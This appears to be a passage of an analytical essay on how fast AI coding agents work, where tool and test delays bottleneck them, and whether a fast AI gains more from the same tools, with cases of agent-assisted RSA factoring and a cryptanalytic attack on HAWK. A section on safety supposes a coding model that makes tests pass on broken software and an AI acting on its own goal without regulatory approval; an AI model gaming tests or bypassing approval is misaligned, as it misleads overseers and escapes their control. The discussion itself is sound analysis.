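*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. Requests took an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls.

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Model generating text | 1.7 min | 28.8 s |
| Tools running | 2.5 min | 0.3 s |
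| Whole request | 4.3 min | 38.3 s |

In a typical request, the tools take almost no time. The average is much higher because a few calls are very slow. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls and 85% of the time spent on tools.

On benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks, the model usually takes the larger share of the running time. Its share was 71 to 98% in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), and *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that tools took 39% on average across three coding benchmarks. Starting the agent and its isolated workspace can also be slow, and took 31 to 48% of the total time in *AgentCgroup* (2026). Benchmark tasks are mostly small and self-contained, whereas the developers in *TraceLab* used agents for research projects in which one command could run for hours.

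None of these budgets includes the time between requests. Waiting for the person took up 64% of the session time that Zhu and colleagues recorded, even with each gap capped at one hour.

### How fast a model writes and reads

The typist's ten bits per second came from counting each character as 1 bit. By the same count, a token is about 4 bits, since a common rule of thumb for English is that a token averages four characters. Zhu and colleagues measured median speeds in daily use of 46.8 tokens a second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex, including the delay before the first token. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at up to 69 tokens a second. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second.

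| Writer | Tokens per second | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fast typist | – | 10 |
| Codex in daily use | 33.9 | 136 |
| Claude Code in daily use | 46.8 | 187 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | 276 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 3,000 |

The models are 14 to 300 times as fast as the typist. These rates are rough, partly because agents write a lot of code, which has different patterns from English prose. The models' rates also include the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but throughput includes only the actions themselves.

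A fairer figure for an agent at work is much lower. The agents in *TraceLab* wrote 186.9 million tokens in 2,783 hours, or 18.7 a second, including time spent waiting for tools. About 41% of Codex's tokens were reasoning. If the share was similar for Claude, the agents produced about 11 non-reasoning tokens a second, or 44 bits. That is only about four times the fast typist's ten bits per second, although no typist keeps up that rate through hours of programming.

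Models read faster than they write. A median Codex step added 886 tokens of new text, about 660 words, and the model started its answer after roughly 3.1 seconds. This implies a reading speed of nearly 13,000 words a minute, more than 50 times the average person's 238. The true speed is probably higher, because the 3.1 seconds may include waiting for a free server. The model could also use about 116,000 tokens of earlier text, and it had already stored most of the calculations for that text. A person would need six hours to reread that much.

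Speed alone can decide a contest. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players. When DeepMind released the games the next month, critics complained that the program had used bursts of precise actions that no person could match. DeepMind then limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, and it still reached the game's top league.

### One token after another

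A model can't write the tenth token of an answer before the ninth, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that the slow part on ordinary graphics chips is repeatedly moving the model's parameters out of memory. Er works for Cerebras, which supplies the chips for Ultrafast. Each chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has enough on-chip memory to hold its share of the parameters.

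Speculative decoding can produce more than one token per pass through a large model. OpenAI describes using a small model to guess the next several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. If the small model guesses four tokens, and each has an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are right, a pass through the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. The large model discards wrong guesses, so they use extra computation but need not make the answer worse.

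Customers can also pay twice the price to run Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* in a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast.

Making a model write faster doesn't speed up the rest of the job. Ultrafast is up to 14 times as fast as OpenAI's standard service, but when Cerebras tested it on the office tasks in GDPval, the whole job went 5.6 times as fast. If the model ran at the full 14-fold speed, Amdahl's law implies that writing took 88% of the original time. Even instant writing would then have made the job only 8.7 times as fast.

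### Fixed depth and written steps

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers, so they can do only a limited number of consecutive calculation steps per token. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers provide has to continue in later tokens.

Suppose someone hides a different coin under each of five cups and rearranges the cups many times, and a model has to say where each coin ends up. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer can solve such problems by writing out intermediate results, known as a chain of thought. Without them, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve the problem for every number of rearrangements, if a standard conjecture about the limits of shallow circuits is true. *Barriers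 to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) states that T written steps are enough to imitate any logic circuit of size T.

Making the layers wider hardly helps, but *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that adding a few more layers as the problem grows probably does. In the cups example, any two rearrangements combine into one, so a model can reduce 1,024 of them to a single rearrangement in ten rounds of pairing, and doubling the number of rearrangements adds only one round. A deep model could therefore track many rearrangements before it had to write anything down. Other calculations, such as following a program in which every line depends on the result of the line before, have no known shortcut.

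Running many short attempts in parallel is often a poor substitute for one long attempt. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that one long chain of thought can match exponentially many short ones on problems such as checking whether two points in a network are connected. Someone who guesses left or right at each of 20 forks in a maze will get through about once in a million attempts. If every wrong turn soon reaches a dead end, a person who turns back at each one needs at most 20 corrections.

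An agent can also get around this bottleneck by writing a short program for the calculation and running it. The computer then carries out millions of dependent steps in the time the model would take to write a sentence.

### Tools that have to wait for each other

If a model asks for several tools at once, the harness can run them together. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, give the total time as approximately:

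T = Σ (time for the model + time for the slowest tool call)

The sum runs over all the steps. Reading three files that take 2, 3 and 5 seconds therefore adds 5 seconds instead of 10.

Agents seldom get this benefit. Yu and colleagues examined 212 long programming runs, in which the average agent spent 9,315 seconds on tools and saved 54 seconds, or about 0.6%, through parallel calls. *SPORK* (2026) reports that only 15 to 25% of tool calls on two benchmarks could run in parallel with the previous call. The agent fixing the discount, for example, can't open the right file until the search has found it.

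Speculative execution starts a tool before the model has called it. Suppose the model takes 10 seconds to produce each call and the tool then takes 15 seconds to run. If the harness guesses the call correctly and starts the tool as soon as the model begins, the step takes 15 seconds instead of 25. If 55% of guesses are right, the average step takes 19.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.28 times.

The measured gains are about that size. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) predicted up to 55% of next actions and cut delays by up to 20%. Yu and colleagues' system was 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three programming benchmarks. It runs each guessed call in a private copy of the project and uses the result only if the model later makes the same call and the files the guessed call read have not changed. In 4,010 checks, it never accepted a result it should have rejected. It does not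 guess edits, because their content depends on what the agent has just read.

Correctly guessing most of an agent's tool calls in advance can still save little time. In *AOSpec* (2026), 17% of the calls by agents that operate a computer took 97% of the tool time. A system that correctly guessed the other 83% of calls would save only 3% of that time.

Sometimes a correctly guessed tool call returns its result while the model is still reasoning. *ETA* (2026) found that reasoning after that point took up 38.9% of the time in the steps it examined. It proposes stopping the reasoning once the model's likely next call stops changing and matches the one already run.

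### Long texts and long chains of steps

In Zhu and colleagues' records, the text an agent works from grows by about 1,750 tokens a step. Claude Opus 5's context window, the most text it can take into account at one time, is a million tokens, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. At that rate, an agent that started from nothing would fill the window in about 570 steps. Long before then, most of the cost comes from rereading old text, which accounted for 59.5% of the estimated cost of the recorded sessions, against 11.2% for writing. Codex also slowed from about 43 tokens a second with short contexts to 29 with long ones.

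A language model may not use a fact even when it is in the context window. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 twenty documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. The model answered correctly about 76% of the time when that document came first and about 54% when it was in the middle. Newer models are much better at finding a single fact in a long text, but combining several scattered facts is harder.

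When the context window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older text with a summary. This happened in about one in ten of the recorded sessions. A summary can omit the reason for an earlier decision, which may be why one developer's agent contradicted its own choice a few hours later.

An agent can instead keep notes in files and look them up, much as the lawyer does with her sheet of paper, but it still has to open the right one. In 2025 Anthropic reported results from one internal test of its own product. Removing old tool results from the context improved performance by 29%, and also adding a memory stored in files raised the gain to 39%.

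The risk of failure also grows with the number of steps. The runs that Yu and colleagues examined averaged 242 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, only 9% of such runs would succeed. At 0.1% per step, 78% would. Early models were far less reliable. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes that the chance of OpenAI's original 2021 Codex model writing a correct program fell by a factor of two to three with each extra operation in a chain.

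This arithmetic overstates the harm from errors when an agent can notice its mistakes. If tests let it catch and repair nine in ten of them, a 1% error rate does no more harm than an uncorrected rate of 0.1%. But the repairs take more steps, and running the tests takes time.

### When more agents help

Several agents can divide the reading and check each other's work, but passing on what they find takes time, as it does in human teams. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from three companies. In some teams the agents worked separately, and in others they had a coordinator, talked to each other, or both. Teams and single agents had matching computing budgets, so a team could not do better simply by doing more work.

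| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software faults | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate. In financial analysis, the best teams raised that rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read the news about a company while another read its filings and a third looked at its operations. Making an object in Minecraft requires looking up a recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object, in that order. Teams split these short sequences into needless subtasks and used up their budget on messages.

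Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but their own results fit this only loosely. The best teams improved on a single agent that already completed 62.9% of the office work, while most kinds of team did worse than a single agent on the command-line tasks, where it completed only 34.4%. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to be a better predictor of whether extra agents help. Their full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly identifies the best arrangement for 87% of the cases held back for testing.

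The experiment also measured success rather than speed, so a team that scored slightly lower might still have finished sooner. The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, and the models are now more than a year old.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had larger teams of agents build web applications and counted the tokens each agent used. Tokens per agent fell until a team had about eight agents, then rose as coordination took more effort than sharing the work saved. If the agents all work at once and at the same speed, a team of about eight also finishes soonest. The total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew, so a team of eight uses more tokens than a smaller, slower one.

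### A slow test suite

Suppose an agent takes an hour to fix a fault. It spends 10 minutes generating text, 5 minutes on searches and other short calls, and 45 minutes on three runs of a 15-minute test suite. This is an extreme case, but tests are often the slowest tool. In *AgentCgroup*, tests took 73% of the time spent on shell commands with one model and 44% with another.

| Change | Generating | Tests | Other tools | Total | Speedup |
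|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 min | 45 min | 5 min | 60 min | 1 |
| Model 14 times as fast | 0.7 min | 45 min | 5 min | 50.7 min | 1.2 |
| Tests spread over many machines | 10 min | 9 min | 5 min | 24 min | 2.5 |
| Both | 0.7 min | 9 min | 5 min | 14.7 min | 4.1 |

The third row assumes that the longest single test takes 3 minutes, so adding machines cannot make a run shorter than that. A faster model reduces the total time by only a small fraction while the tests are slow, but once they are sped up, it cuts the remaining 24 minutes by nearly two-fifths.

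More agents would not help much here, since one agent is enough to keep the test suite running. The agent could save more time if, after its first two edits, it ran only the tests that cover the discount, and then ran the full suite once at the end. But it might then find a fault elsewhere in the program later.

### Which delays engineering can remove

Slow generation is an engineering problem, and it has been shrinking. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for a task on a benchmark of computer use, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra completes more of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol itself contributed to improvements in low-level code that cut OpenAI's cost of running its models by 20%. Start-up delays, unreliable use of long contexts and tests that run on one machine when they could run on twenty are also engineering problems.

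Some of the waiting that looks unavoidable comes from the agent loop making tool calls one after another. Yu and colleagues took six consecutive tool calls from a real run and traced which files each one read and changed. The longest chain in which each call depended on the one before it was four calls. If all six calls took the same time, an ideal harness could have finished them in two-thirds of the time, but no harness could have done better without changing the work.

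The remaining delays come from the task itself. An agent can't use a search result to guide an edit until the search has run, and it must do the steps of a calculation without a shortcut in order, however fast each step becomes. Other delays come from the world outside the computer. A program that slowly uses up memory may fail only after running for 24 hours, and a faster model would not make it fail sooner. The agent could measure memory use for an hour and extrapolate, but it would miss a fault that starts in the twentieth hour.

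## Whether an AI without the human limit would gain more from the same tools

The four-step argument about tools is that people became powerful by adding tools to a slow brain, so an AI with a faster core reasoner could gain more from the same tools. The argument depends on this difference in speed, which already exists in programming. Most of a programmer's day goes on reading, deciding and typing, and an AI agent is already faster at all three. However, a fault that appears only after 24 hours delays the agent and the programmer equally.

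The first step, that people gained their power largely through tools, is broadly right, but some of the gain came from having more brains and training them better. There are about 8 billion people today, compared with perhaps a few million before farming, and schools teach most of them to read and calculate.

The second step, that slow choices limited what people could gain from tools, holds for some jobs but not others. In the notebook sessions that Titov and colleagues logged, the computer ran code only 9% of the time, so the person was the slow part. But the human limit of ten bits per second doesn't hold back someone heating a greenhouse.

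The third step is too strong, because today's AI still has a limit, though a higher one than people have. Agents in daily use produce only about four times as many bits per second as a fast typist, not counting the agents' reasoning.

### The case for a much larger gain

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three ways a mind could surpass people. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do things that people can't. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better organisation or a better mind.

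He also points out that electronic components can be ten million times as fast as neurons, and that digital minds can be copied with their skills intact. Copying matters as much as speed, because a company that trains one good model can run a thousand copies of it, which it can't do with a good engineer.

Yudkowsky and Soares, writing for If Anyone Builds It, imagine an AI that can do everything an augmented person can do, but ten thousand times faster. It would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. Zheng and Meister note that roads were designed for human drivers, who process ten bits per second. They suggest that once the last human driver retires, engineers could rebuild the roads for machines that process kilobits per second, and that people should then stay off them.

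### A reasoner a hundred times as fast

The benefit of thinking faster depends on how long the tools take. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, some spent thinking and the rest waiting for tools, and an AI with the same tools does the thinking 100 times as fast. The last two columns show how much faster the person and the AI would each finish if the tools became twice as fast.

| Tools' share of the 100 hours | Time for the AI | AI's speedup over the person | Person's gain from faster tools | AI's gain from faster tools |
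|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 h | 50 times | 0.5% | 34% |
| 10% | 10.9 h | 9.2 times | 5% | 85% |
| 50% | 50.5 h | 2.0 times | 33% | 98% |

This supports the fourth step. When tools take 10 of the 100 hours, doubling their speed saves the person and the AI five hours each. The person still needs 95 hours, but the AI needs only 5.9 and could almost finish a second job in the time saved.

The table also shows how soon tool speed limits the gain from faster reasoning. In the agent sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, tools took more than half the time of the average request, so a model 100 times as fast would complete those requests only about 1.7 times as fast.

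Other tools replace thinking, and these help a fast reasoner less. If a set of sums takes a person 100 minutes by hand and one minute with a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet saves 99 minutes. A reasoner that could do the sums 100 times as fast as the person would save no time by using it. The argument is much stronger for tools that someone has to direct, such as a compiler or a telescope, than for calculators.

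### Why unchanged goals are a safety problem

An AI's goals, so far as it has any, come from its training and are part of its core reasoner, so better tools don't correct them. Suppose training has left a coding model with a slight tendency to make tests pass even when the software doesn't work. In a chat window, it produces some bad code that a person can throw away. With access to a company's servers and a thousand copies of itself, the same model could do far more damage.

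Developers can test a model only with the tools they give it. Connecting it to a new tool later may increase its abilities without any retraining that would prompt another round of tests. The old tests may also have little bearing on the new situation, since a model that has never had access to a bank account, for example, has had no chance to misuse one.

People went from making stone axes to making nuclear weapons with much the same brain. If they managed that at about ten bits per second, a faster reasoner might go further with the tools it has. But language models have already had part of that gain, because they learned in training from the writing, mathematics and software that people took thousands of years to produce. They therefore have less left to gain than the comparison with human history implies.

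### Two factoring records

In 1991, according to Scientific American, the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers and challenged people to find the two primes that multiply to make each one. RSA encryption is safe only while nobody can do this for the numbers in use. The record stood at 829 bits (binary digits) from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of his company's agent, Devin. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) then gave the factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis had found with Claude.

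Lu used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve. Factoring 1,649 shows the idea behind it on a small scale. Dividing 41² and 43² by 1,649 leaves remainders of 32 and 200, whose product is 6,400, or 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 114, so 1,649 divides 114² − 80², which is 34 × 194. The number 34 shares the factor 17 with 1,649, which gives 1,649 = 17 × 97.

Most of the work is sieving, the search for remainders that combine in this way. Different machines can search different ranges, so sieving is almost perfectly parallel. In *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo puts Lu's whole computation at about 4,900 days of work for one GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once. That is about 13 years. The computation took about two weeks, so roughly 350 GPUs were running at a time.

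The agents helped rewrite CADO-NFS, an open-source program, for GPUs, tune it and organise the run. People had used the same program to set the 2020 record, which took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). Lu estimates that sieving now costs about a tenth of what it did with the best previous method. Without that saving, the job would have needed about 39,000 GPU-days and cost about $3.3 million instead of $414,000.

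People supplied the algorithm and the original program, and the speed came from hundreds of GPUs. The agents contributed skilled programming that nobody had published in six years. That may be because the work was hard, or because few people saw a reason to do it after the prizes ended in 2007. No team of programmers attempted the same job without agents, so we don't know how much time the agents saved.

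The 896-bit number needed about 2.6 times as much work as the 862-bit one, by the usual formula for the sieve's running time. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that Weis also ran the work on idle GPUs and that 2,048-bit keys are still out of reach. By the same formula, a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit one. Faster programming can't close that gap, though better mathematics might narrow it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents worked with cryptographers in November to find a cheaper way of factoring 1,024-bit keys.

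### An attack found in 60 hours

The second case came closer to research. HAWK was a candidate for a US digital signature standard, and its security depended on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would allow an attack if anybody could find such a symmetry efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found one. This cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

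Finding and checking the attack took 60 hours, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The experts had other work and several copies of Mythos were running at once, so the nearly 300-fold difference in time doesn't measure how much faster the model processes information. The work also cost about $100,000, enough to pay a cryptographer $100 an hour for half a year. A cryptographer who spent that time only on HAWK might have found the attack too.

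Running several copies helped for a reason that has little to do with speed. Two copies looked into the idea behind the attack, and one rejected it as infeasible. The other kept going and found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. They mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The knowledge came from the model and from published papers. The cryptographer Matthew Green observes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that everybody in the field knew. He adds that too few people have studied problems like this to be certain that no good attacks remain.

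That is the best evidence for the argument from these cases. The tools for breaking HAWK were available, but skilled people had not given the problem enough hours of attention.

Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Anthropic puts the improvement at a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still far from practical, and Green doubts whether all of the gain would remain if somebody worked out every detail. To do this, the model wrote about a billion tokens in roughly a week, or 1,650 a second, which is as much as 35 coding agents would write at the speed that Zhu and colleagues measured. A person would need about 26 working years to read it all.

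The researcher's part was small but possibly decisive. The model first wrote that nobody could improve on the known attacks, and later proposed switching to a different cipher. Over three days of work on the seven-round version, the researcher sent three messages telling it to stay with the target and look for something worth publishing. The messages contained no cryptography and, as Anthropic quotes them, total fewer than 60 words, or about 300 bits.

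### Judgement and cheap checks

Those messages suggest that judgement may matter more than speed. Anthropic reports that an earlier message had pointed out that models tend not to try the problem because they think it's impossible, and that this led Mythos to rewrite its own set-up to search for new ideas. It then found some that helped against a six-round version. But a few hours into the work on seven rounds, it was still looking for simple attacks on a cipher that experts had studied for 25 years, and writing faster would only have led it to try more of those attacks.

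Green describes a related weakness in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*. In advanced research, a model can be helpful up to a point and then suddenly clueless, though newer models get further before this happens. Past that point, a faster model would probably only produce wrong answers sooner.

Speed can make up for weak judgement when results are quick to check. Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of working. With 300 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one works, and a computer can find out which by running them. Without a way to tell which attempts work, picking one of the 300 is no better than making a single attempt. Green finds that models are even better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones, so a person might have to check all 300.

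Anyone can check Weis's factors with one multiplication, and can check the HAWK attack by seeing whether it recovers a key. Research results are often harder to check, so these cases probably overstate how much speed would add to research in general. Companies also chose to publish these successes, and nobody has counted the failed attempts. Models may well develop better judgement, but that gain would come from the core reasoner rather than from tools.

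### Experiments and institutions that keep their own pace

Bostrom accepts that the outside world would seem very slow to a fast mind. To an AI that thought ten thousand times as fast as a person, waiting a day for a laboratory result would be like waiting 27 years. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might cope partly by being tiny or by living in a virtual world.

Planning can reduce the number of waits. Suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated and a test takes a day. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 days on average. A chemist who mixes drops from half the samples, tests the mixture and keeps halving the suspects needs ten days. If she instead numbers the samples in binary and prepares a mixture for each of the ten digits, using the samples that have a 1 in that position, she can test all ten mixtures at once and read off the contaminated sample's number after one day. Few real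 problems are this tidy, and a faster reasoner could spend more thought on designing experiments for the others, but it would still have to wait a day for a test like this one.

Institutions take longer still. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, so disclosure took at least four weeks, over ten times as long as the discovery. The government had asked for proposals in 2022 and had not yet chosen a standard. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop that can stop a thief at once because its managers decided what to do months earlier. Institutions could deal with fast AI the same way if they set their rules in advance, at least for the situations they foresaw.

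Unlike physical delays, which affect everyone, institutional delays affect only those who follow the institution's rules. A company that uses AI to design a drug has to wait for the regulator's approval, but an AI pursuing its own goal might act without approval. Institutional delays are therefore a weaker limit in the cases that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Tools made for people

Much of the world's software, like the roads Zheng and Meister describe, was designed for people. An AI agent that books a train ticket through a website has to look at a picture of the page, find the right box, fill it in and wait for the next page. With a direct link to the booking system, it might need to send only one short message.

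This handicap is shrinking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra with an improved harness completes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor. But it scored only 72.6% on a harder benchmark of computer use.

Agents can also rebuild the tools, as Lu's did when they moved CADO-NFS to GPUs. People do this too, and Engelbart called it bootstrapping. An AI that rebuilds its tools is no longer using the same ones as people, so its advantage could be larger than the argument implies, if people let it make the changes.

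### Sharing the gain

Lu and Weis got their records by delegating to agents, whereas the argument compares people with AI as if they were competing. If people can hand the slow parts to an AI and keep the results, they gain from its speed as they would from any other tool.

The AES attack shows that the time people take to check results limits this gain. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. Even if the model had found the attack instantly, the project would have taken about four weeks instead of five. Experts would have been quicker, and computer-checkable proofs would help, though Green warns that someone still has to make sure such a proof is about the right statement.

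An AI working for itself would also have to check its results, since a mistaken attack is useless, but it could do so at its own speed. If it checked results as quickly as it discovered them, it could finish a project like this every two weeks, while people who insisted on understanding each result would need five weeks. People could share the gain by trusting the AI's own checks, but they would then be relying on its judgement instead of their own, so its goals would matter more.

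### What would count against the argument

AI companies now sell some models at two speeds, so researchers could test this directly. They could run the same model in its standard and fast modes, which keeps its knowledge and judgement the same, and give each version a fixed number of hours on open-ended work. Half the runs would have only basic tools, and the other half would also have large computers, specialised software and laboratory equipment. Experts would grade the results without knowing which version produced them.

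Suppose the standard version produces 10 good results with basic tools and 20 with better ones. If the argument is right, better tools will more than double the fast version's output, for example from 30 to 90. If its output instead goes from 30 to 60 or less, speed has not increased the proportional gain from better tools. Finding this across many kinds of work would be strong evidence against the fourth step.

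A comparison with people would test whether an AI gains more from the same tools. Researchers could give an AI and a group of human experts the same software, the same $100,000 budget and different ciphers that few people have studied. If the experts found equally good attacks in about as many weeks, the HAWK result would be due more to new funding for the work than to any advantage of the AI.

The argument could also be true but unimportant, because it implies large gains only where reasoning is the slow step and someone or something can recognise a good result. If most valuable work consists of waiting for experiments or making choices that nobody can check, even an AI that reasons a thousand times as fast as a person would pull ahead slowly.
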